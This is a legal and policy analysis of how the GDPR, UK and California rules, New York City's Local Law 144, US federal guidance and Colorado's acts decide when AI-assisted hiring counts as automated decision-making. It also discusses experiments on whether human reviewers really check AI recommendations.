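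The employer therefore needs an exception. Consent is a weak basis because an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. For the contract exception, EU regulators accept in their guidelines that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications. With 1,000, a recruiter who spends three minutes on each would need 50 hours, which is tedious but possible. The Commission's rewording would help the employer most with this exception. Even if the exception applied, rejected applicants could still ask for a human to intervene.

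The recruiter opens only the top 50 of the remaining 600 files, so a low rank leads to rejection every time for the other 550 applicants. This reliance on the ranking is at least as strong as the reliance in SCHUFA, so the ranking is probably an automated decision about those 550. It is probably not one about the top 50, since the recruiter reads their files and interviews some of them before rejecting any of them.

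The software's maker does not necessarily have to answer to the 550. SCHUFA was a *controller*, an organisation that decides for itself why and how to process personal data. Many makers of recruitment software process applicants' data only on the employer's instructions, which makes the employer the controller for both the ranking and the refusal. In that case the test applies at an earlier step in the workflow, but the employer is still responsible and must be able to explain a ranking that somebody else designed. Its contract with the maker should secure the information it needs to do so.

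Summaries are less likely to count, because a summary need not score anyone or propose a result. That could change if the recruiter rejected people based only on the summaries, without opening the CVs. However, SCHUFA concerned a numerical prediction, and it is unclear how a court would apply "draws strongly" to a paragraph of text.

The draft recommendation at the end again raises the question of whether a manager's signature counts as real human involvement. If the manager follows the recommendation in 49 cases out of 50, and SCHUFA applies to scores and proposals used within one organisation, an applicant can argue that the recommendation was itself the decision. If SCHUFA doesn't apply to them, she has to show that the signature was not real human involvement.

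## Tests of whether a human was really involved

A manager who signs a refusal to hire may have read the file and agreed with the software, or may have clicked a button without reading anything. The EU's data-protection regulators, the UK Parliament and the California Privacy Protection Agency have each written a test to tell these cases apart. Real human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, unless an earlier score already counts as the decision, as in SCHUFA.

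### What the reviewer has to do

The EU regulators wrote in WP251 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", a phrase repeated in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The EU regulators say the reviewer should have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. They also tell organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how far a person takes part and at what stage. These WP251 passages appear in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD).

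The Dutch Data Protection Authority acknowledged in March 2025 that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. In its draft, the regulator added that reviewers must use their authority to overrule the software when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The guidance it published that July also requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

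Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers declare that a given kind of case does or does not qualify. In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, proposed criteria in draft guidance titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under the draft, a reviewer should meet the criteria for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks, and the review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

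In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so employers are working from a draft.

The table compares the European criteria with California's three conditions for human involvement, which Faegre Drinker quotes in full.

| | WP251 | ICO draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision, with discretion | To make or change the decision |
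| Competence | Required, but not explained | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Material to consider | All the relevant data | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| Timing | Organisation records the stage | Before the decision takes effect | No separate condition |
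| Records | In the impact assessment | Of how the person took part | None in the definition |

The difference in the row on material to consider could decide cases. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews that data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager seems to have looked only at the records that produced the flag. California's wording would also require her to consider any other relevant information, such as a message from the employee explaining that his train was cancelled. California's condition is better because a person who sees only the data the software used has little basis for disagreeing with its result.

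None of these tests sets a minimum for how often a reviewer must disagree. The ICO wants the review to happen when it can still have an "actual impact on the outcome", but a reviewer who agrees every time could still meet that test.

### What California's earlier draft covered

In November 2024 the California agency's board voted to move forward with a broader definition. According to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, it covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitate[s]" it. The last of these, the "key factor" test, applied no matter how careful the human reviewer was.

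The agency dropped this part in May 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had urged the agency to be cautious to avoid stifling the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. An employer with a careful reviewer now falls outside the rules, however much weight the reviewer gives the score.

The agency estimated how many businesses the redraft removed from the rules, but it did not isolate the effect of this change. It also counted businesses, not people, so its estimates do not show how many applicants or borrowers lost a notice. The share of businesses covered could be lower than the estimated 10%, because a covered firm can escape the rules by assigning someone to review the output.

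### Reviews that existed on paper

Uber argued in the Dutch courts that people had checked its software's decisions about drivers. In one of three linked cases, the company had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there had been no personal contact. The lower court accepted Uber's argument, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the appeal court found that on the facts the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

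The other two cases concerned drivers' requests for their data from Uber and its competitor Ola. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* reports that, across the three judgments, the court found that decisions including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores" met the test for automated decision-making. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

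The appeal ruling shows that a court will look at what reviewers did, not just whether the company employed any. That puts pressure on companies to keep evidence, since drivers cannot know what Uber's review team did.

The dispute grew in August 2026, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber replied that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A court may therefore have to decide again whether Uber's reviews were real.

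An older American case shows how brief a symbolic review can be. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims where the treatment did not match a diagnosis on Cigna's list, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

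The doctors were qualified and had the authority to approve a claim, so they would have met two of California's three conditions. They would have failed the remaining one, which requires reviewing the output and other relevant information, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Job titles and formal powers prove very little in a case like this, so the evidence of human involvement has to come from what the reviewer read.

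### Whether a qualified reviewer changes the result

The legal tests assume that a reviewer with knowledge, information and authority will correct the software when it is wrong. Recent experiments give reason to doubt this, though their results differ on how closely people follow AI.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates: two qualified white men, two equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate. A participant who chose three qualified people therefore had to favour one group. The first round had no AI. In later rounds, participants saw AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased towards one group.

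For high-status jobs, participants favoured the white candidates 49% of the time without AI. When the simulated AI favoured white candidates in about 74% of cases, participants did so in 75%. When it recommended only white candidates, participants favoured them 90% of the time, and when it recommended only the other candidates, this fell to 9%. Previous hiring experience made no significant difference. The recommendations could strongly affect even participants who rated them as poor.

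This is strong evidence that recommendations steer people, but the design made them easy to follow. The four suitable candidates were equally good, so participants gave up nothing by accepting the software's choice. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so we can't tell whether people would have noticed a plainly bad recommendation. The researchers discarded the rounds in which someone chose that candidate, about 15% of them, so the results come from relatively attentive participants. Employers often choose among nearly equal applicants, and the experiment is realistic enough in those cases to be worrying.

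*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality in its predictions, while the "fair" system left them out. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well in a real task, so they had a reason to take good advice.

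The professionals often did not follow the AI's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation. They were also no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one.

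The AI's bias still affected the results. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the generic system, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and also against Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap, but the professionals overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. A reviewer can therefore pass on the software's bias and also add her own.

This result also makes it harder to use override rates as evidence of human involvement. The professionals departed from the recommendation in nearly half the cases, which would satisfy almost any auditor, yet the generic system still reversed the direction of gender discrimination. Even when a high override rate shows that people are making their own choices, the software may still have a substantial influence on who gets the job.

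*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about human judgement. On a real recruitment platform, it compared recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, automatic matching of candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. This supports giving reviewers time, but it is weaker support for a final sign-off, because recruiters who search a database form their own view of the candidates before seeing any software recommendation.

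The experiments show that a person can meet the legal criteria while her decisions closely follow the software, though they do not show that review is useless. Wilson's participants had full authority to choose, could read every CV and had roughly a minute for each suitable one. If they had been recruiters in California who knew how to use the recommendations, their employer would have had a good argument that the rules did not apply.

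### Whether requiring oversight makes things worse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 article. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency that bought it and the company that built it shift the blame to front-line employees. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

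He was writing about governments, but his argument applies more strongly to the UK and California tests. Adding a reviewer made a system look safer under the policies he studied, and under these tests it also removes legal duties. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* openly lets employers choose between real human involvement, which takes them out of the rules, and automated decisions with safeguards. An employer that overestimates its reviewers will choose the first, and its applicants will get neither real human involvement nor the safeguards.

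Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey according to which only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. But the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The two sources cover different groups of employers, but the findings may also differ because many companies count a review that the ICO would not.

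Defenders of human review reply that these are management failures, which an employer can fix. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions, takes roughly this position. It warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. In one of its examples, summarised by Simmons & Simmons in *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications but were too busy, too poorly trained and under too much pressure to do so.

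The supervisor's checklist includes training with realistic scenarios, decision logs, audit trails and management metrics, according to DLA Piper. The Joint Research Centre team recommends guidelines on when to override, a way for reviewers to justify overrides, and monitoring of the final decisions for bias. The professionals it interviewed asked for such guidance, but they also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which training is unlikely to change.

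The evidence for these remedies is uneven. The platform study supports allowing more time. On training, Wilson and colleagues found that people who took a test of unconscious bias before screening chose less stereotypically, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Logs can show an employer that its review isn't working, but they don't directly improve anyone's judgement.

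So the reply answers part of Green's first argument and little of his second. Good management can make a review more than a formality, but if a ranking measures the wrong thing, even a conscientious reviewer can help only the applicants whose files reach her. Legislators can limit the harm by making fewer duties depend on the reviewer's involvement. Colorado's act, for example, provides for human review after an unfavourable decision, and under the European Commission's draft guidelines a person's involvement does not by itself change how the AI Act classifies a system.

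### Evidence of involvement in the hiring workflow

The employer in the hiring example needs different evidence at each step. The filter removes 400 of the 1,000 applicants and, as described so far, nobody looks at those 400. Checking a sample of 20 would not help under the ICO's draft, because the other 380 would still have had no human involvement.

Under the ICO's draft, software does not make a decision if it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A UK employer could also argue that a cut-off of three years' experience is such a rule, but the filter in the example requires years in a *similar* job, so the software has to judge which jobs are similar. That is closer to the ICO's example of a lettings platform that evaluates a person's history and predicts risk, which the regulator counts as making a decision.

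After the ranking, the recruiter opens the top 50 files. The log of opened files, which is the best evidence here, supports real involvement for those 50 applicants and rules it out for the other 550. A statement that the recruiter "reviewed the ranking" would not change this, because she would have looked only at the output.

The same log matters for the AI-written summaries. If the recruiter rejects someone after reading only the summary and the score, she has seen two outputs and none of the original information. Her review would probably fail both California's condition on other relevant information and WP251's requirement to consider all the relevant data. An employer that wants to rely on her review should require her to open the CV before she can record a rejection.

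The last step, where the manager signs the draft recommendation, is harder to judge. Three measurements would help, each with limits.

**Minutes per case.** A very short time per case can show that there was no real review, as the Cigna figures do. A longer time doesn't prove that there was one, since Wilson's participants had about a minute for each suitable CV and still followed the AI closely. The employer should also measure how long the file was open, because a recommendation can stay on screen while the manager is away.

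The employer should be able to show that the manager opened the CV and the interview notes, and preferably that she wrote down her own view before seeing the recommendation. The order matters because a person who already has an opinion can notice when the recommendation differs from it.

**Override rate.** If the manager followed the recommendation in 49 of 50 cases, she may have been deferring to the software, or the software may have been right. The sample is also small, so one override in 50 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 11%. In 2019, the ICO sensibly treated frequent agreement as a reason to ask for more evidence, not as sufficient proof. It advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the output, since their decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's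 *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

An employer can get that evidence by having a second manager decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendations. If she disagrees with the software in 15 cases out of 100, and the first manager, who sees the recommendations, disagrees in only 2, the recommendations are probably changing the first manager's mind in many of the cases where the two managers differ. If both disagree with the software in only 2, the high rate of agreement is harmless. The employer should also check which applicants benefit from overrides, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment used theirs partly to favour the kind of people they preferred.

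The employer holds nearly all of this evidence, which is a serious weakness of the tests. A rejected applicant must show that the review was a formality before the rules on automated decisions apply to her, but she may need those rules to find out how the review worked. The Uber drivers got further than most because they could sue over access to their own data and the court did not simply accept the company's description of its reviews.

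## Tests that compare the weight of AI with other factors

The threshold in New York City's hiring law depends on how much the AI's output counts compared with everything else the employer considers. The law could therefore apply to a manager who reads every file carefully but gives the software's score more weight than anything else in it. California's rules on automated decisions would not apply to her, because she was really involved in the decision. US federal agencies have a similar-sounding test, "principal basis", and Virginia's legislators put the same phrase into a 2025 bill, which the governor vetoed.

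### New York City's three situations

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November of that year. The law bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation.

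The law covers software whose "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The ordinary meaning of "substantially assist" is broad enough to include a ranking that saves a recruiter a week of reading, even if she gives it little weight in her decision.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed the phrase after two rounds of public comment. Its rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). Under them, an employer uses a covered tool only in one of three situations:

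- **Sole reliance.** The employer relies on the output alone, "with no other factors considered".
- **Greatest weight.** The output is one of a set of criteria, and the employer gives it more weight than any other criterion in the set.
- **Overruling.** The employer uses the output "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review concluded that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the only or most significant factor in the decision. That fairly summarizes sole reliance and greatest weight but understates overruling. Suppose interviewers choose whom to hire, but company policy blocks anyone they choose who scored low on a personality test. The score makes no difference to most candidates, but a human conclusion is overruled each time the policy blocks a hire.

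The greatest-weight rule does not require AI to supply most of the decision. A score that counts for 30% meets it if seven other criteria count for 10% each. A score that counts for exactly half does not meet it if an interviewer's rating makes up the other half, because neither outweighs the other. (Colorado's regulators, in their draft examples, would cover a score with the same weight as the interviewers'.)

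The rules are more generous to applicants about timing. They define "screen" as determining whether someone should be "selected or advanced", so each stage of hiring counts separately. In one of the department's examples, an employer that uses a tool only to screen CVs and schedule interviews still needs the audit, even though the tool does not make the final choice.

### Five scores and one human rating

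Suppose an employer gives each finalist six marks from 0 to 100. Five come from AI: a CV match, a skills test, a personality test, an analysis of a recorded interview and a prediction of how long the person will stay. Each counts for 16%. The sixth is an interviewer's rating, which counts for 20%:

total = 0.16 × (sum of the five AI scores) + 0.20 × (interviewer's rating)

The AI scores count for 80% of a candidate's total, and the interviewer's score counts for the other 20%. Ana averages 80 on the AI scores and gets 40 from the interviewer, for a total of 72. Ben averages 60 and gets 100, for a total of 68. Ana gets the job although the interviewer rated Ben 60 points higher. If two candidates' AI averages differ by more than 25 points, the interviewer cannot change their order even by giving the one with the lower AI average 100 and the other 0.

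The employer still has a good argument that the law doesn't apply. The employer doesn't rely solely on AI, since it also considers the interviewer's rating. No AI score has the greatest weight, since each counts for 16% and the rating for 20%. Ben could say that the software overruled the interviewer, but the employer would answer that her rating was one input to the decision and not a conclusion. The employer's reading is probably right, because the greatest-weight rule would be almost redundant if AI scores "overruled" a human rating whenever they led to a different result than the rating favored.

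The answer changes if the five scores count as one criterion, which then outweighs the rating by 80% to 20%. Other arrangements give equally odd results:

| Weights | AI's share | AI scores read separately | AI scores read as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI scores at 16%, one human rating at 20% | 80% | Not covered | Covered |
| One AI score at 40%, three human ratings at 20% | 40% | Covered | Covered |
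| One AI score at 50%, one human rating at 50% | 50% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Five AI scores at 20%, no human rating | 100% | Not covered, on a literal reading | Covered |

The last row is the best argument against reading the scores separately. None of the five scores outweighs the other four, and the employer doesn't rely on any one alone, so a literal reading leaves a fully automated decision outside the rules, even though the law expressly covers software that "replace[s]" human decision-making. The only textual support for reading the scores separately is the singular phrase "a simplified output" in the rules, and courts commonly read a singular noun to include the plural.

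It is harder to say when several scores should count as one criterion. If one product generates all five scores and also displays an overall score, the overall score is an output with a weight of 80%. If the five products come from unconnected makers, the employer can point out that the law requires a bias audit of each *tool*, which suggests that each should be assessed separately. The employer can also ask why only the AI scores should be added up. In the table's second row, the three human ratings add up to 60%, so if they also count as one criterion, the AI score no longer has the greatest weight. Adding up both sides turns the rule into a majority test, which is arguably more sensible but departs from the department's wording.

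An applicant might instead argue that the final total is also a score and that the employer relies on nothing else. This argument probably fails if a person chose the weights, because the rules cover only techniques in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance. It would be much stronger if software had learned the weights from past hires.

Even where an employer has written down the weights, they are an imperfect measure of influence. If every finalist's AI average falls between 70 and 75, those scores can move the total by at most 4 points. Interviewer's ratings between 20 and 100 can move it by 16, so the interviewer largely decides the outcome despite having only 20% of the weight. Influence also depends on how much the AI scores overlap. If each of the five varies among candidates as much as the interviewer's rating does, and they are unrelated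 to one another, their combined contribution to the total varies about 1.8 times as much as hers. If they rise and fall together, perhaps because all five draw on the same CV, it varies four times as much. The case for counting several scores as one is therefore strongest when they measure the same thing.

### Two meanings of "principal basis"

The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 (2025) sets rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on such things as civil rights, safety or access to employment. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

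The memo does not define "principal basis", but the word "a" before it suggests that a decision can have several. A score that counts for as much as the interview could therefore qualify, though it could not in New York. A score weighted at 16% might qualify too, since the rating is weighted at only 20%, but "principal" would mean little if all six criteria were principal. Agencies have to evaluate the AI's "specific output", which gives them some reason to look at each score separately. Careful human review does not rule out a high-impact finding, because the memo allows one with or without human oversight.

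The Virginia General Assembly's bill, the *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (HB 2094, 2025), used "principal basis" very differently. Under its definition, an output was the principal basis if someone used it to decide without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or "meaningful consideration by a human". This tests whether a human was involved, not how much weight the output received, so a score would not be the principal basis if a manager thought carefully about it and then gave it 95% of the weight.

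The definition is also ambiguous. It may require that both human review and meaningful consideration are missing, in which case a token signature is enough to avoid the law. Or it may require only that one is missing, in which case the signature doesn't help. Each reading makes part of the definition redundant, since a person who takes no part cannot give anything meaningful consideration. The second reading is preferable because it gives "meaningful" some effect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*, took the phrase to mean simply that a system operates without human oversight.

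The bill's other definitions narrowed its scope further. A high-risk system had to be "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a "substantial factor" in one. A substantial factor had to meet the principal-basis test and be capable of altering the outcome. In Virginia, "substantial factor" was therefore at least as high a threshold as "principal basis", although it sounds lower. The bill also exempted systems intended for a "preparatory task", and the maker of a ranking tool would surely have claimed that exemption.

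### When nobody has written down the weights

Most managers read the AI score, the CV and the interview notes and then decide without using a formula. A legal test of whether the score had the most weight may therefore have no answer, because the score may not have had a definite weight.

The manager's own account is weak evidence. She may say honestly that the interview mattered most, but the CV-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that people are poor judges of what influenced them. The Office of Management and Budget acknowledges that AI creates risks when the people making a decision do not know "to what extent the AI influenced" it, but its threshold still requires agencies to judge the extent of that influence.

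An employer could try to estimate the weights from past decisions by testing statistically whether the score or the interview rating better predicts whom the manager hired. This requires many decisions, and the results can mislead because the score and the manager's choices often depend on the same facts. If long experience raises an applicant's score and the manager also prefers experienced applicants, the score will predict her choices even if she never looks at it. Some criteria also have no fixed weight. A required licence, for example, rules out a candidate who lacks it but doesn't affect the choice among candidates who all hold one.

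In practice, the test can be applied to one stage at a time, as New York's definition of "screen" allows. In the hiring workflow, nobody looks at the applicants the filter removes, so the employer relies solely on the filter at that stage. The filter is a covered tool if it uses a trained model to determine which past jobs are "similar", but probably not if it only compares years of experience with a fixed minimum. The recruiter then uses only the ranking to decide which files to open, so the employer relies solely on the ranking at that stage too, however carefully she reads the files she opens.

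The rules fit the other steps less well. Converting a CV from a PDF does not produce a simplified output, though tagging applicants with skills does. A neutral summary is neither a prediction nor a classification, so it probably falls outside the rules even if the recruiter reads nothing else. The draft recommendation after the interview is clearly a simplified output, but whether it has the greatest weight depends on how the manager reaches her decision, which cannot be inferred from how often she agrees with it. An employer's policy that the recommendation must never be the most important factor is weak evidence of what she does.

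### What employers did with the New York threshold

An employer in New York decides for itself whether its tool meets the definition, and it doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides the tool doesn't. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) examined the result. In October and November 2023, a few months after the rules took effect, 155 students searched for the bias audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each as a keen job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers (5%), notices from 13 (3%), and both from only 11.

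These figures don't give a compliance rate, mainly because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit doesn't use AI, uses it in a way the rules don't cover, or is breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and 124 of the 391 had no New York job open at the time. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

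Wright and colleagues also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company published a bias audit but added a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on such tools, but that does not exempt them if the output has the greatest weight. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use the same model and only one of them be covered, because the test depends on internal practice.

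New York State's Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one compliance problem among the 32 companies it examined. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*.

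The city promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in general under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money and staff.

Some of the evidence points to enforcement as a cause, as well as the definition. The department and the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies under the same rules, so the gap between 1 and 17 must come mainly from how they checked. Auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Those employers had accepted that the law applied. They may have feared that the results would help someone sue them for discrimination, and they had little reason to fear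 the city, which relied on complaints.

The 23 replies are better evidence about the definition than the low number of published audits, which fits both explanations. The replies show that employers cite the definition to explain why they have no duties. They don't show that the employers are wrong, since some of the 23 may not use AI in hiring at all. The law did have some effect. One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers avoiding them even though nobody was enforcing the law.

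Stricter enforcement would help with unpublished audits and careless checks. It would help less with an employer that says its recruiters give the interview more weight than the score, because even an inspector with full access to the files would have to work out what the recruiters were thinking. Wright and colleagues would therefore drop the comparison of weights and cover any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses the result. They concede that the present rule may encourage employers to rely less on AI. Their proposal would remove that incentive and require audits even of tools that recruiters really do ignore. The extra audits seem acceptable in New York, where employers that use the same tool can share an audit if they contribute their own data.

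A smaller change would keep the threshold but require employers to disclose when they claim to fall below it. Under M-25-21, hiring for federal jobs is on a list of uses presumed to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. An official who decides that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it. If New York had required the same of employers, the students could have counted how many had a scoring tool and claimed to be exempt, and the city would have known which claims to check first.

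## Tests of whether AI affected the outcome

Colorado's 2024 act applied if an AI output could have changed a decision. Its 2026 act applies if the output affected the decision and was more than a trivial part of it. Neither test requires comparing the output's weight with that of other factors, so a score that counts for 15% of a hiring decision could meet either one.

### From "capable of altering" to "affects"

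The 2024 act covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. A substantial factor was anything generated by an AI system that assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This threshold was lower than the word "substantial" suggests, because a score that a manager consulted could qualify even if she would have reached the same decision without it.

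Colorado's act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* also lists risk-management programmes and impact assessments among the duties. Even an employer using one CV-scoring product could have owed all of them. After businesses objected, legislators postponed the act to 30 June 2026 (Braidwood, 2026), and then repealed it before that date.

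Under the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act, technology "materially influences" a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis factor" that someone uses in making the decision and if it also affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The AI Policy Working Group's March draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), already contained both conditions.

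The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" makes a violation harder to prove. An investigator can often tell whether a score is capable of altering a decision from the software's settings and the employer's hiring procedure, before anyone has applied. To show that the score affected a refusal, the investigator must find out what happened in that case, and often what the manager was thinking.

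It also creates a timing problem, because the employer must notify applicants before it uses the technology, when it can't yet know whether an output will affect anyone's result. A cautious employer will therefore post a notice about every tool that scores or ranks people, which takes little effort because the act allows a public notice.

### Whether the result must have been different

On a strict reading, an AI output affects the outcome only if the result would have been different without it. Suppose an employer gives the interview 80% of the weight and an AI score 20%, and hires anyone with a total above 70. An applicant gets 65 in the interview and 60 from the AI, for a total of 64. With the interview alone, the applicant would have had 65 and still failed. With an AI score of 95, she would have had 71 and got the job. Whether the AI score changed her result depends on whether we compare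 it with no score or with a higher one.

The strict reading also leaves very few people with rights. If 1,000 people apply for one post, at most one of the 999 rejected applicants would have got it without the software. Only that person would be entitled to an explanation, and nobody could tell who it was.

At the other extreme, any score that someone used would count as affecting the outcome. The act supports this reading by listing "scoring" and "ranking" among its examples of how an output affects an outcome. But then the requirement that the output affect the outcome would add almost nothing to the requirement that someone use it. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, rightly insists that the legislators required both.

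A reading between the two fits the text best. The output must have contributed to the result, for example by putting the applicant below a cut-off or giving the manager a reason to reject her. Nobody has to prove that she would otherwise have been hired. A score that the manager saw but disregarded would not count.

### How small a "de minimis" factor is

Colorado's legislators let the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by rule. In August 2026 the state's Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, asked the public to choose between two standards for when a factor is de minimis, or too small to count.

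Under the broader standard, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A factor with more impact than that counts even if other factors mattered more. Under the narrower standard, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may be de minimis if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role". Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that the broader standard probably covers a recommendation that only slightly influences a decision, while the narrower one lets employers argue that a person's independent analysis determined the outcome. The 20% score in the example above would count under the broader standard but probably not under the narrower one.

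Business groups wanted a higher threshold. CCIA complained that "non-de minimis" is far easier to meet than California's "replace or substantially replace". The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. Crenshaw, who welcomed the narrower standard, said the department had adopted it in an interim draft by then.

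The broader standard fits the act better. "De minimis" ordinarily means negligible, and a factor can be more than negligible but far from substantial. The narrower standard also brings back the need to compare the weights of different factors, which causes so much trouble in New York. It reuses the phrase "substantial factor" from the repealed act but gives it a more demanding meaning than it had there.

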